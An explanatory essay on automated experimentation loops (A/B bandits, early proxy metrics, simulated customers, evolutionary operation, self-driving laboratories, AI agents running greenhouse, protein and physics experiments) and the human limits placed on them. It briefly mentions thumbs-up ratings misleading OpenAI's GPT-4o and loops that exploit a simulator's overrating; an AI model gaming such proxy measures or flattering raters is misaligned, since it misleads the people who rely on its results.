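A bandit helps most when one version is clearly bad. If a new page converts 2.5% of visitors instead of 5%, showing it to 760,000 people loses 19,000 purchases, and a bandit would avoid most of that loss. If the rates are 5.0% and 5.1%, an even split loses only 760 purchases, and the bandit also needs a great many visitors to tell the versions apart.

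The uneven split can also distort the comparison. Suppose two versions are identical, and 4% of weekday visitors and 8% of weekend visitors buy. The algorithm splits 10,000 weekday visitors equally. After a lucky streak for version A, it sends A 9,000 of the 10,000 weekend visitors. A's overall rate is then 6.6% and B's is 4.7%, even though the versions are identical. Comparing the versions separately for each day removes this error. Late results are harder to handle, because an algorithm that must wait a month for each sale has few results to guide its choice for the next visitor.

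### Early outcomes

A team can shorten the wait by measuring something that happens sooner or more often than the result it wants. If 30% of visitors click and 5% buy, detecting a 2% relative rise in clicks takes about 93,000 visitors per version, an eighth of the number needed to detect the same relative rise in purchases.

The risk is that the early measure changes and the later one doesn't. In Airbnb's test, both measures rose, but searches that used filters rose by 9.8%, 35 times as much as uncancelled bookings. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a worse case at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where executives had chosen the company's share of all search queries as a long-term criterion. During one test, a bug made the results worse, so people had to search more often to find what they wanted, and the number of queries rose. Thumbs-up ratings misled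 OpenAI in a similar way with GPT-4o.

An early outcome can safely substitute for a later one only if the change affects the later outcome entirely through the early one. A discount probably fails this condition because it can raise this week's orders by bringing forward purchases customers would have made next month.

### Simulated customers

A language model simulating a customer can answer in seconds, so a loop can again run hundreds of trials a night. Even an unreliable simulator is useful for choosing which ideas to test on real people. Suppose 10% of ideas are good, and 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones pass the simulation. About 21% of the ideas that pass would be good, so 24 live tests would include about five good ideas, compared with 2.4 if the ideas were picked at random.

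Repeated optimisation is riskier than a single round of filtering, because a loop that rewrites an advert 300 times to raise a simulated customer's rating will find wording that the simulator overrates.

Companies can check a simulator against live tests they have already run. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) does this for a model called UX-1, using 318 past website experiments. The new version won 137, the original won 113 and 68 were inconclusive. Always picking the new version would be right in 55% of the tests that had a winner, so a useful simulator has to do clearly better than that. The model should also be checked on tests it cannot have read about in training.

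### Sales, pricing and service

Sales to other businesses are about the hardest case for a loop, because there are few of them. Suppose a company pursues 200 possible deals a month and wins 20%. To detect a 10% relative improvement, to 22%, it needs 6,400 deals for each of two versions of its sales pitch. That would take more than five years, by which time the product and the market would have changed. An agent can still tune steps that happen more often, such as getting replies to a first email, but replies are early outcomes with the same risks as clicks.

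Companies can change prices easily, but the effects on customers are hard to reverse. Customers who discover that others paid less may lose trust in the company, and those who have seen a low price may wait for it to return. The groups in a price test can also affect each other. If a hotel offers one group a lower price and that group books more rooms, fewer remain for the other group, so the test overstates the effect of the lower price.

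Customer service has many more trials, but the easy measures can mislead. Salesforce's *Agents Run the Loop. Only Your Business Knows the Score* reports that AI agents at Telepass, an Italian mobility company, handle 40,000 conversations a week and resolve 87% of them without a person. The figure has no control group, and it does not show how many of these customers would have found the answer anyway or whether any gave up. It also does not show whether a loop tuned the agents better than people would have. Salesforce itself says that good figures for individual tasks don't show that the business did better.

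Such vendors' claims are much weaker evidence than Meta's A/B test, which found a 0.23% rise in searches. A company could get comparable evidence about its customer service by randomly assigning customers to a system tuned by an agent or one tuned by staff, then comparing repeat contacts, refunds and lost customers over several months. For sales, it could randomly assign whole regions, though with only a few dozen it would detect only large effects.

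### Small steps in a running factory

Factories faced the same problem long before AI. In 1957 the statistician George Box, who had worked for the British chemical company ICI, published a method called evolutionary operation. Box argued that a plant should produce information about how to improve the product as well as the product itself. Operators vary the settings so slightly that every batch is still good enough to sell:

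1. They choose two settings, such as temperature and pressure, and a small step up and down for each.
2. They run the four combinations of high and low, plus the current settings as a reference.
3. They repeat this cycle until the average differences stand out from the noise.
4. They move the standard settings to the best combination and start again, or try different settings if nothing made a difference.

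This is hill climbing directed by people, and its small steps make it safer but slower. Suppose the yield of identical batches varies with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and a small temperature step changes the yield by 0.5 points. After *n* cycles, the standard error of the estimated effect is 1/√*n* points. The effect reaches two standard errors after 16 cycles, or 80 batches, which takes 27 days at three batches a day. Halving the step for extra safety would roughly halve the effect and raise the time to more than three months.

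The experiment costs little because the factory would have made those batches anyway. An agent could tune a live process the same way, with a program that refuses any step larger than people have approved. The agent would not find better settings far from the current ones, since it might have to pass through settings that spoil the product to reach them.

Six Sigma, which Motorola introduced in the 1980s, covers more of the work around the experiments. Its usual cycle has five steps: define the problem, measure the process, analyse the causes, improve the process and control it so that the gain lasts. Autoresearch has no separate analysis step because it can just try an idea. When a trial loses a day's production, it is often cheaper to look for the cause first. Most tuning loops also lack the control step and stop measuring a change once they have accepted it.

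Motorola and General Electric credited Six Sigma with saving them billions of dollars, but these were the companies' own figures. They are weak evidence that the method worked, because they cannot show how much the companies would have saved without it.

### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory connects an algorithm that chooses experiments to robots that carry them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much this speeds up the search for better materials. They use the acceleration factor:

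acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the algorithm needs to reach the same result

The reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Most of them compare the algorithm with random sampling, which few scientists would use. Only the 1.3 compares an algorithm with people. It comes from a simulated search for the best temperature, in which the algorithm needed 10 trials and the experts needed 13 or 14. The experts had little trouble because there was only one setting to tune. An algorithm's advantage may well be larger when there are many settings.

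A second comparison with people, on a chemical reaction with ten dimensions, supports this. Fifty chemists and a classical algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, each tried to raise the yield. They looked up recorded results in a table instead of running new experiments. The chemists' yield was 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the table, which none of the chemists did.

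People therefore did better when there were few trials, as is usual when feedback is slow. If each experiment took a month, the chemists would stay ahead for most of a year. Adesiji and colleagues found that an automated loop's advantage over random sampling peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting, so a process with six settings would need 60 to 120 experiments to reach that peak.

Some claims of acceleration have no measured comparison. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a laboratory that found a catalyst in 5 weeks, where conventional work would have taken an estimated 60. Scientists also edited the model during the search to add their knowledge of the chemistry, so the algorithm alone does not account for the speed.

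### A year of greenhouse trials

Ding and Feng (2026), in *SlowLab*, tested language models on slow, irreversible trials. Each agent ran four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. A crop takes 180 days, so the agent had time for about eight full crops. For each crop, it set the day and night temperatures, carbon dioxide, lighting and two ventilation controls. It could stop a crop early, but then lost it. At the end it recommended one set of controls, which the researchers scored on three years of weather the agent had not seen.

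| Method | Profit margin, € per m² | Gain over its own starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 33.62 | 4.28 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 | 1.27 |
| Standard grower setting, no experiments | 29.34 | none |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 | 2.05 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 | 2.65 |

After a year of experiments, the three language models ended up close to a standard setting that required no experiments. This is partly because the classical method started from that setting and used a statistical model fitted to other simulated sites, while the language models had to start from their own guesses. In a pilot, ordinary Bayesian optimisation without this help scored below the standard setting, so the result is better evidence for the value of a good starting point than for classical algorithms in general. All three language models were also low-cost, and stronger ones might do better.

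Ding and Feng also tested whether measurements taken during the season helped, since these arrive months before the harvest. The measurements did not improve any method's result. The language models planted all four compartments at once and then replanted them all at once, so measurements taken in between could not change what they planted. Planting two of the compartments later would have let them use what they had learned from the first two.

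### 36,000 protein mixtures

A laboratory can make up for slow trials by running thousands side by side. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this in work announced in February 2026. The companies wanted to make proteins more cheaply without living cells, using a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other chemicals. GPT-5 designed plates of 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. A program checked that every design was physically possible, robots prepared the plates, and the reactions generally ran for 20 hours.

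The project tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months, but GPT-5 had only six rounds to learn from the results. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

People contributed a good deal of the improvement. In the first round, the yields of identical mixtures varied by more than 40% on some plates, so Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions until the robots could dispense them more accurately. Before the fourth round, staff improved the DNA and the cell extract and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the previous record. Performance then jumped, but there is no way to tell how much each change contributed.

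The published figures suggest another limit on GPT-5's share of the credit. The cost of a litre of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, but cheaper chemicals account for only about a sixth of this saving. The rest came from using less DNA and cell extract, and the laboratory's standard protocol set both amounts. GPT-5's choices probably mattered more for the higher yield, although the better DNA and extract would have raised that too. Smith and colleagues did not give a classical algorithm or a team of scientists the same robots for comparison.

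The result also depends partly on the test protein. When the researchers used one of the best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, six had yields high enough to see in a standard test. A company that wanted a different protein might have to repeat part of the search.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science. The project supports this for reactions that fit into a tiny well and finish in a day, but robots cannot iterate that quickly on a crop or a clinical trial.

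### More hypotheses than experiments

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues built a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that tests ideas about yeast (*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, 2026). It finds patterns in databases and turns them into hypotheses, such as that extra arginine makes yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Language models design the experiments, and robots grow the yeast and measure the results. One of the researchers, Ross King, had earlier worked on Adam, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as the first robot scientist.

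The system generated 1,933 hypotheses, and the researchers assessed nine. The yeast's resistance changed in the predicted direction in three cases, changed in the opposite direction in three, and showed no clear effect in three. The hypotheses also predicted that the added substance would build up inside the cells, and both predictions held only for arginine and caffeine.

One of the three correct predictions came from a second pass, in which the system used data from an earlier experiment to choose a new substance to test. That is weak but encouraging evidence that it can learn from its results. The system also saved an experiment by using data it already had to reject one hypothesis. Brunnsåker and colleagues still needed people to prepare solutions, move some plates and files, and review safety. Fewer than one in 200 hypotheses were tested, so better selection or more robots would help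 far more than generating more hypotheses.

### Instruments that drift

When a loop repeats a test, software gives nearly the same score, but an instrument may not. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that noticed this in their own experiment. The agents had derived a rule for how many calibration measurements they needed to predict how electron spins in a diamond respond to microwave pulses. Before testing the rule, they set ten accuracy criteria and chose control measurements that should not change.

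The first run met all ten criteria, but two controls failed. An agent found that the signal had risen 7.6% over the morning and jumped a further 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The agent in charge therefore called the run inconclusive, although the result supported their theory. They kept the criteria and changed the procedure so that the instrument switched between settings faster and in random order. The next full run passed every check. The measured value was 40.0, against a prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3, while the rival methods predicted zero.

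The case shows that agents can reject a favorable result, but people had built a system that required them to. One agent reviewed the others' work, and a failed control automatically ruled out a positive verdict. A loop that checked only an accuracy score would have accepted the first run. In a tuning loop, the same drift would have made later candidates look better than an incumbent measured early that morning.

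In a second diamond experiment, Reed, Daly and colleagues had an agent calibrate a magnetic resonance instrument from scratch until the instrument could measure frequencies to within about 1 hertz (*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, 2026). They advise letting an agent vary settings within a safe range but requiring a person's approval for any action that could be harmful or irreversible. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes stricter limits for a chemistry laboratory, where the agent can choose measurements within bounds that researchers have approved but cannot control the instrument directly.

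Businesses can use both safeguards. A program can cap the size of a discount and the share of customers who see it, whatever the agent proposes. Drift is as common in shops as in laboratories, since demand changes with the season, the weather and competitors' prices. A loop that compares this week's sales with last week's will credit the agent for extra sales caused by a public holiday. Testing the proposed version and the current one at the same time, on randomly assigned customers, prevents this error, but such A/B tests are slow because they need many visitors.
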